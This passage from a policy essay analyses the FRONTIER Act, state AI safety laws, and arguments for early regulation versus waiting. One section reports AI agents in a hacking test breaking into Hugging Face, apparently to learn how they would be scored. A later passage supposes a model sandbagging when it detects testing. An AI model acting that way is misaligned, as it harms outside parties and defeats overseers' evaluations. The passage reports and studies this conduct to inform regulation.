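The spending tiers resemble Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies instead of models. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, one sponsor, Scott Franklin, says the bill is meant to cover the handful of companies with the most powerful models and spare start-ups. The revenue test has a gap similar to California's, but smaller. A company that spent $5 billion on AI and had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier.

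**Verifiers.** The top tier goes further than any state law. A federal verifier would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, including those for models it uses only internally, whereas an Illinois auditor checks compliance. A model meets the federal standard if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects $50 billion in benefits from a model and estimates a 2% chance that it causes a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the model passes. At 6%, the expected harm rises to $60 billion and the model fails. The result therefore depends on a probability that nobody can currently estimate well enough to tell 2% from 6%.

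The verifier's duty to report between regular assessments is more promising for abrupt risks. If the verifier concludes that "emergent model capabilities" or other new information undermine an earlier finding that the precautions were adequate, it must tell the government within seven days. A discovery triggers this duty even if the company never releases the model. If the verifier thinks a catastrophe may be imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

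If a verifier had seen Mythos Preview's first hacking results at the end of February and taken a week to reach a conclusion, the verifier would have had to report by the middle of March, about three weeks before the public announcement. This assumes the verifier was looking, since a company must give access on request but the verifier has to know what to request.

The bill tries to prevent the race among auditors that Bullock fears in Illinois. Verifiers would need a federal licence and would have to prove their independence from the industry. They could lose the licence if a model they had approved lacked adequate precautions. But the bill protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proves wilful misconduct, and Bullock had named the fear of such lawsuits as the only thing that would discourage careless audits under the Illinois law. Preventing careless audits under the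 federal bill would therefore depend almost entirely on officials being willing to revoke licences.

Those officials would also need to know what makes an assessment good. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, wants Congress to give CAISI much more money so that it can supply shared test methods, while other officials handle licences and enforcement.

**Emergency orders.** The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the limits on these orders. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Penalties reach $10 million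 per violation per day.

No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. The government could then hardly have cited an imminent catastrophe to justify using export controls against Fable 5. It would have had to give written reasons, and a way to bypass a model's filters might not have met the standard.

The bill lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. It also tells them to consider more efficient training methods, which usually justify lowering it. If such methods let a model gain a dangerous ability with less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, officials could not extend the law to that model without a new act of Congress. Even a very large developer's framework would only have to cover its models above the threshold.

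If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, officials would have until late December to write the rules for licensing verifiers. If the first verifier got its licence in March 2028, the largest companies would have until March 2029 to hire a verifier. At the current rate of growth, frontier training compute would rise about 15-fold in the 20 months between the bill's passage and that deadline.

**State law.** According to Trahan's office, which names the three existing laws as targets, states could no longer impose their own duties on developers for transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. General laws would still apply, as would rules on how people use AI. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue companies that break the federal rules. Bullock had called this kind of exchange, limited to what the federal law replaces,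 "a very reasonable compromise". The value of the exchange depends on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. If the department neglected the law, states could not impose their own duties instead.

California can fine a company at most $1 million for an incident report that arrives 30 days late. The bill would count each day as a separate violation, so the maximum would be $30 million.

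The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no later action as of early September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse and have to be reintroduced unless both chambers pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, finds that members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules but notes that any bill will have to survive a possible presidential veto.

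### An attack that began in a test

Two days before Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, on a date unrelated to any product launch, OpenAI was already dealing with the kind of event that most of these rules do not cover.

Earlier that month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and concluded that the agents' main aim was probably to learn how the company would score the test.

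A duty triggered by release would not have helped, because the attack came out of a test inside the company. Either the model was new and its public report was not yet due, or it was already on sale and OpenAI had published the report before the attack. With a compute trigger, officials would have learned only that a large model existed, which they could have guessed.

California's incident rule applied whether or not a model had been released, but its definitions fit the event poorly. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that injures nobody does not qualify. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the behaviour occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's evaluation was designed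 to elicit hacking, but not hacking of an outside company, so lawyers could argue either way about whether this exception applied. If the category covered the event, OpenAI had 15 days to report it. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force.

The FRONTIER Act would do better here. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, even if no one is injured, and gives the developer 72 hours to report it. The report must state whether the incident arose from internal use. However, the bill's list of definitions does not cover "loss of control", and a company might argue that it never lost control because it could have switched the agents off at any time.

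The June order would have made no difference either, because it covers access to a model before release and does not regulate the company's own tests. The incident also shows a general problem with capability triggers, which is that testing whether a model can carry out attacks requires letting it try. A law that requires earlier and more frequent hacking tests creates more chances for one to go wrong, so it also needs rules for containing the model during the test.

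Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, drew a similar conclusion. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August he was pushing for a September committee vote and new language on containment. A containment duty could apply as soon as a company starts testing a model for dangerous abilities. The start of testing is the only trigger in these laws and proposals that could have required precautions before the attack on Hugging Face, rather than a report after it.

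California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case may lead other developers to secure their tests better. But the court will have to decide after the fact which precautions OpenAI should have taken, because SB 53 does not specify how a developer must contain a model during a test.

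## The arguments for acting early and for waiting

Lawmakers in California and the European Union had to decide what to demand of AI developers before anyone could say which models would be dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert advice behind SB 53, quotes an early statement of the evidence dilemma, in which a government that waits for stronger evidence may no longer be able to prevent harm if AI capabilities make "sudden leaps".

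Advocates of precaution want developers to prove a model safe before they build or release it. Advocates of adaptation would start with light duties that produce evidence and tighten them later by rule. Advocates of restraint would rely on existing law until harm is demonstrated.

### Proof of safety first

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. For example, an airline that finds a crack in a wing grounds the plane even if the wing will probably hold. Price complains that well-qualified commentators on AI forget this principle. Showing that an AI catastrophe is unlikely is not enough to show that governments can disregard it.

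Environmental treaties contain a related idea, the precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) finds this weak version sensible. He objects to stronger versions, which forbid an activity until someone proves it safe, because regulation carries risks too. For example, approving a new drug may harm patients, but refusing it leaves them untreated, so a strict principle would forbid both.

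Defenders of precaution therefore often limit it to possible catastrophes whose probability nobody knows. An article in Lawfare argues that AI policy should follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst case. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule with two offers. One gets you either $100 or a bullet, and the other gets you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the rule favors the second offer because its worst outcome is less bad.

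Gardiner applies the rule only if there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is realistic and unacceptable, and people would lose little they care about by avoiding it. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, points out that ruling out the worst cases for AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He adds that earlier writers applied the rule to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that these examples now look badly dated. Still, he concludes that strong measures against a possible AI catastrophe are reasonable if it would be imprudent to wait and learn.

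In Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to this position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and release. Officials could also limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. But apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months. At the current rate, frontier training compute would grow about 11-fold in that time.

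Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves and must not repeat that failure with AI.

### Light duties that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. A duty to register a model or document its risks is a process rule. Casper and his colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they consider it a reason not to postpone process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

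They list 15 measures, including outside risk assessments, reports on compute and security, and registration of frontier models even if a company never releases them. They would also let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. At present, lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the document in a lawsuit. A company that carefully records a hazard can therefore be worse off than one that avoids looking for it.

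California's disclosure law and the revised FRONTIER Act both follow this approach. Hashim and colleagues call the revised act the least prescriptive of the three bills they compare. Unlike the July version, it leaves stronger state laws in place.

A government also needs some way to turn new evidence into new rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, describe programmes that commit in advance to re-examining a rule and gather evidence for the review. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to review its air quality standards every five years. The agency first focused on visible black smoke. When studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, it changed the standard to cover particles under 10 micrometres, and later tightened it for those under 2.5. Congress also paid for extra research timed to the reviews.

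Such programmes are rare. McCray and colleagues examined 32 American initiatives for revising rules, and only five qualified. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept them. Even the EPA missed its five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after people sued.

IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) describes a conference on applying adaptive regulation to newer fields, including self-driving cars and synthetic biology. AI would need a much faster review cycle than air pollution, because frontier training compute would grow about 3,000-fold in five years at the current rate.

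### Waiting for demonstrated harm

Advocates of restraint think governments regulate badly when they don't yet understand a problem. Casper and colleagues quote and respond to several of them. Martin Casado, a technology investor, wants lawmakers to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Representative Zoe Lofgren and others opposed California's SB 1047 because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would lead to mass casualties. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

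Existing law already covers many harms involving AI. Hacking is a crime even if an AI model wrote the exploit, and victims can sue a negligent developer. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would by default apply each industry's laws to its use of AI. He asks what a ban on recursive self-improvement would prohibit, and whether a company would break it by using a coding agent to improve its training software. He also worries about private testing firms, because before the financial crisis banks paid the agencies that gave their risky securities top ratings.

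Yet Lorica supports incident reports, security requirements for training, and independent evaluators with access to internal models. Londono also thinks light rules could address core concerns without sacrificing innovation. In practice, then, a policy of restraint can resemble one of adaptation.

Casper and colleagues reply that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more evidence, and used the call to delay rules until long after people needed them. AI companies, too, produce or fund much of the research on their own products. This history is a reason to ask who is calling for more evidence, but it does not prove them wrong. A more serious problem with waiting is that the first demonstrated harm from an abrupt risk may be the catastrophe the law was meant to prevent.

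Waiting can also lead to hasty rules. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. But in October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) described the administration's unpublished framework as licensing in all but name. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

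### Decisions that nobody can reverse

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, showed that the chance to learn more is a reason to put off an irreversible step. Suppose a government can dam a valley for a benefit of 10, or for 9 if it waits a year. The untouched valley is worth either 0 or 16, with equal probability, and a study will show which within the year. Damming the valley now yields 10, while committing now to preserve it yields 8 on average. Waiting for the study yields 12.5 on average, because the government can then build the dam for 9 if the valley is worth 0 and keep the valley if it is worth 16.

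The result does not depend on a dislike of risk. A government that waited but ignored the study would build the dam for 9, so the study is worth 3.5. Waiting is worth 2.5 more than building now. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how these two quantities, both called option values, are related.

Publishing a model's weights is like building the dam, because nobody can recall the copies. The argument therefore supports delaying the release, but not delaying the law. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, concludes that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. A legal power to halt a model is such an option, because officials can hold it without using it. All three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would create such a power, as would a Senate draft that Stan (2026)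 describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Advocates of restraint can use the same reasoning against regulation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that policy costs can be irreversible too, for instance when firms must buy equipment with only one use. A developer that redesigns its data centres to meet a misguided standard cannot get the money back. This is a good argument against detailed technical requirements, but a much weaker one against a reporting duty, which a president can end in a day, as Trump did in 2025.

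### What waiting costs

A simple calculation shows where the three positions disagree. Suppose precaution costs C and always prevents the harm. Without it, a harm of size L occurs with probability p. If the government waits, it discovers a real danger in time with probability s and then takes the precaution after all. On average, waiting costs

p(1 − s)L + psC

The L term is the harm that comes without enough warning, and the C term is the cost of precautions taken after a warning.

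If C is 1, L is 100 and p is 2%, acting now costs 1, while waiting costs about 0.22 when s is 0.9 and about 1.41 when s is 0.3. The two policies cost the same when s = (pL − C) / (p(L − C)), which is about 0.5 here. Waiting costs less only when s is above that value.

Abruptness matters because it lowers s. Suppose an authority needs four months to confirm a danger, issue an order and make companies obey. If the warning time is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months, the authority succeeds two times out of three, and waiting is the better choice. Now suppose progress doubles in speed and the warning time shrinks to between zero and six months, while the size and probability of the harm stay the same. The authority then succeeds only one time in three, and acting now is better.

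An authority that needed only two months would be back to two times out of three. The case for adaptation is that light duties can raise s in this way without the full cost of precaution. Suppose registration and testing rules cost 0.1 and raise s from 0.3 to 0.6. The total cost is then about 0.91, less than the cost of either acting now or waiting. But if the rules raise s only to 0.5, the total is 1.11 and full precaution is cheaper. Advocates of adaptation therefore have to show that the duties produce useful warnings as well as documents.

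*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects a policy of observing severe harms first and mitigating them afterwards. But it supports deferring work on some risks, on the grounds that safeguards are easier to design once people know how a capability arises, and that AI progress does not usually involve large jumps if the inputs increase continuously. A company that trains its next model with ten times the compute does not meet that condition.

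### Disputes about the numbers

Nobody knows p or L for an AI catastrophe. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. The choice of numbers can decide the result. With C still at 1, waiting is cheaper only if s is above these values:

| Chance of harm if nobody acts | Harm of 100 | Harm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
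| 0.5% | Waiting is cheaper at any s | 0.80 |
| 2% | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Advocates of precaution point to the right-hand column, where even a 0.5% chance of harm justifies acting now unless warnings are quite reliable. Advocates of restraint answer that anyone can justify any rule by imagining a large enough disaster. Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic helps a little, but people disagree about which threats are realistic.

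A regulator can sometimes decide whether a rule is worth adopting without knowing how likely each outcome is. In one of Sunstein's examples, a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, so even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. A duty to report large training runs might pass this test because it costs little, but a long halt to training would not, because both its costs and benefits could be enormous.

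**Precaution may fail.** If it prevents the harm only half the time, acting now has an expected loss of 2 in the original example, with 1 from the precaution and 1 from the harm it fails to prevent. Waiting also has an expected loss of 2 if a warning never comes in time, and less if one might. Advocates of precaution reply that late measures fail more often than early ones, for example because someone has already stolen the model.

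**Rivals abroad may not comply.** The same arithmetic applies if half the danger comes from foreign developers who ignore the rule. Precaution could increase the danger if it lets a less careful developer take the lead. The usual reply is that a country whose companies are ahead can delay somewhat without losing the lead, and that its government can negotiate with others in the meantime. This is more convincing when the delay is weeks rather than years and when the lead is large. Light reporting duties hardly raise the problem because they barely slow developers down.

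**Delaying a model forgoes its benefits.** If postponing a model loses benefits worth another 1, C rises to 2 and waiting to legislate is better at any s above zero. Precaution can also cause harm directly. If a rule had kept Mythos Preview from everyone, Anthropic's partners could not have used it to find flaws in their own software. Supporters of early action can reply that a good rule would have allowed access for vetted defenders, as Anthropic did, and that most benefits of a delayed model still arrive later. But some patients would die before a delayed treatment arrived, and advocates of waiting are right to count such losses.

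**Warnings may be false.** The formula leaves out the cost of precautions against a danger that doesn't exist. If there is a 10% chance of a false alarm when the model is harmless, the expected cost of waiting rises by about 0.1. False alarms may do more harm later by leading officials to stop believing the alarms.

### Rules that take effect on a test result

A legislature can write a strict rule now that takes effect only if a stated test result occurs. For example, a statute might bar developers from selling a model without approval once any comparable model has completed a certain simulated network attack in half its attempts. Companies make similar promises, often called if-then commitments, in their safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

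People who disagree about p can agree on a rule like this. Someone who expects no model to pass the test for 20 years expects the rule to impose almost no burden until then, while someone who expects a model to pass next spring will have the protection in place. The legislature also debates the rule in advance, without pressure from an emergency or a company with a finished product.

Suppose a sign of danger has an 80% chance of appearing in time, testers then have an 80% chance of recognising it, and the government has an 80% chance of acting on it. Multiplying these gives an s of 0.51, almost exactly where the two policies cost the same. If the rule applies automatically, the government's 80% becomes 100% and s rises to 0.64, which reduces the cost of waiting from 0.99 to 0.73.

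But the rule may not hold the first time it applies. When a model passes the test, its developer has already paid for the training, while the harm is still hypothetical. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, warns that politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money immediately and its benefits are far off. Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, and a legislature can likewise amend a statute. If the rule has only a 50% chance of holding, s falls to 0.32 and waiting costs about 1.37. A legislature that skipped stricter measures because it trusted the rule would then have made the wrong choice.

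The test may also miss the danger. If a model detects that it is being tested and performs worse than it could, it may never produce the result that should trigger the rule. Even if it does produce that result, a company can dispute whether the test conditions matched those in the statute.

In all five programmes that McCray and colleagues studied, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide on the rule, which may offer some protection. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft in 1974, critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of having resisted the accident investigators' recommendations. Congress then made the investigators' agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, fully independent. Authorities have since carried out more than 80% of its recommendations, which number well over 10,000. An AI law could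 likewise let an independent body, rather than the developer or a department eager to promote AI, decide whether a model has passed the test.

The law could also allow outsiders to sue if officials ignore the result, since lawsuits started several of the EPA's overdue reviews. And it could keep the restriction in force until the legislature lifts it in a public vote, so that opponents could not get rid of it by waiting for officials to do nothing.
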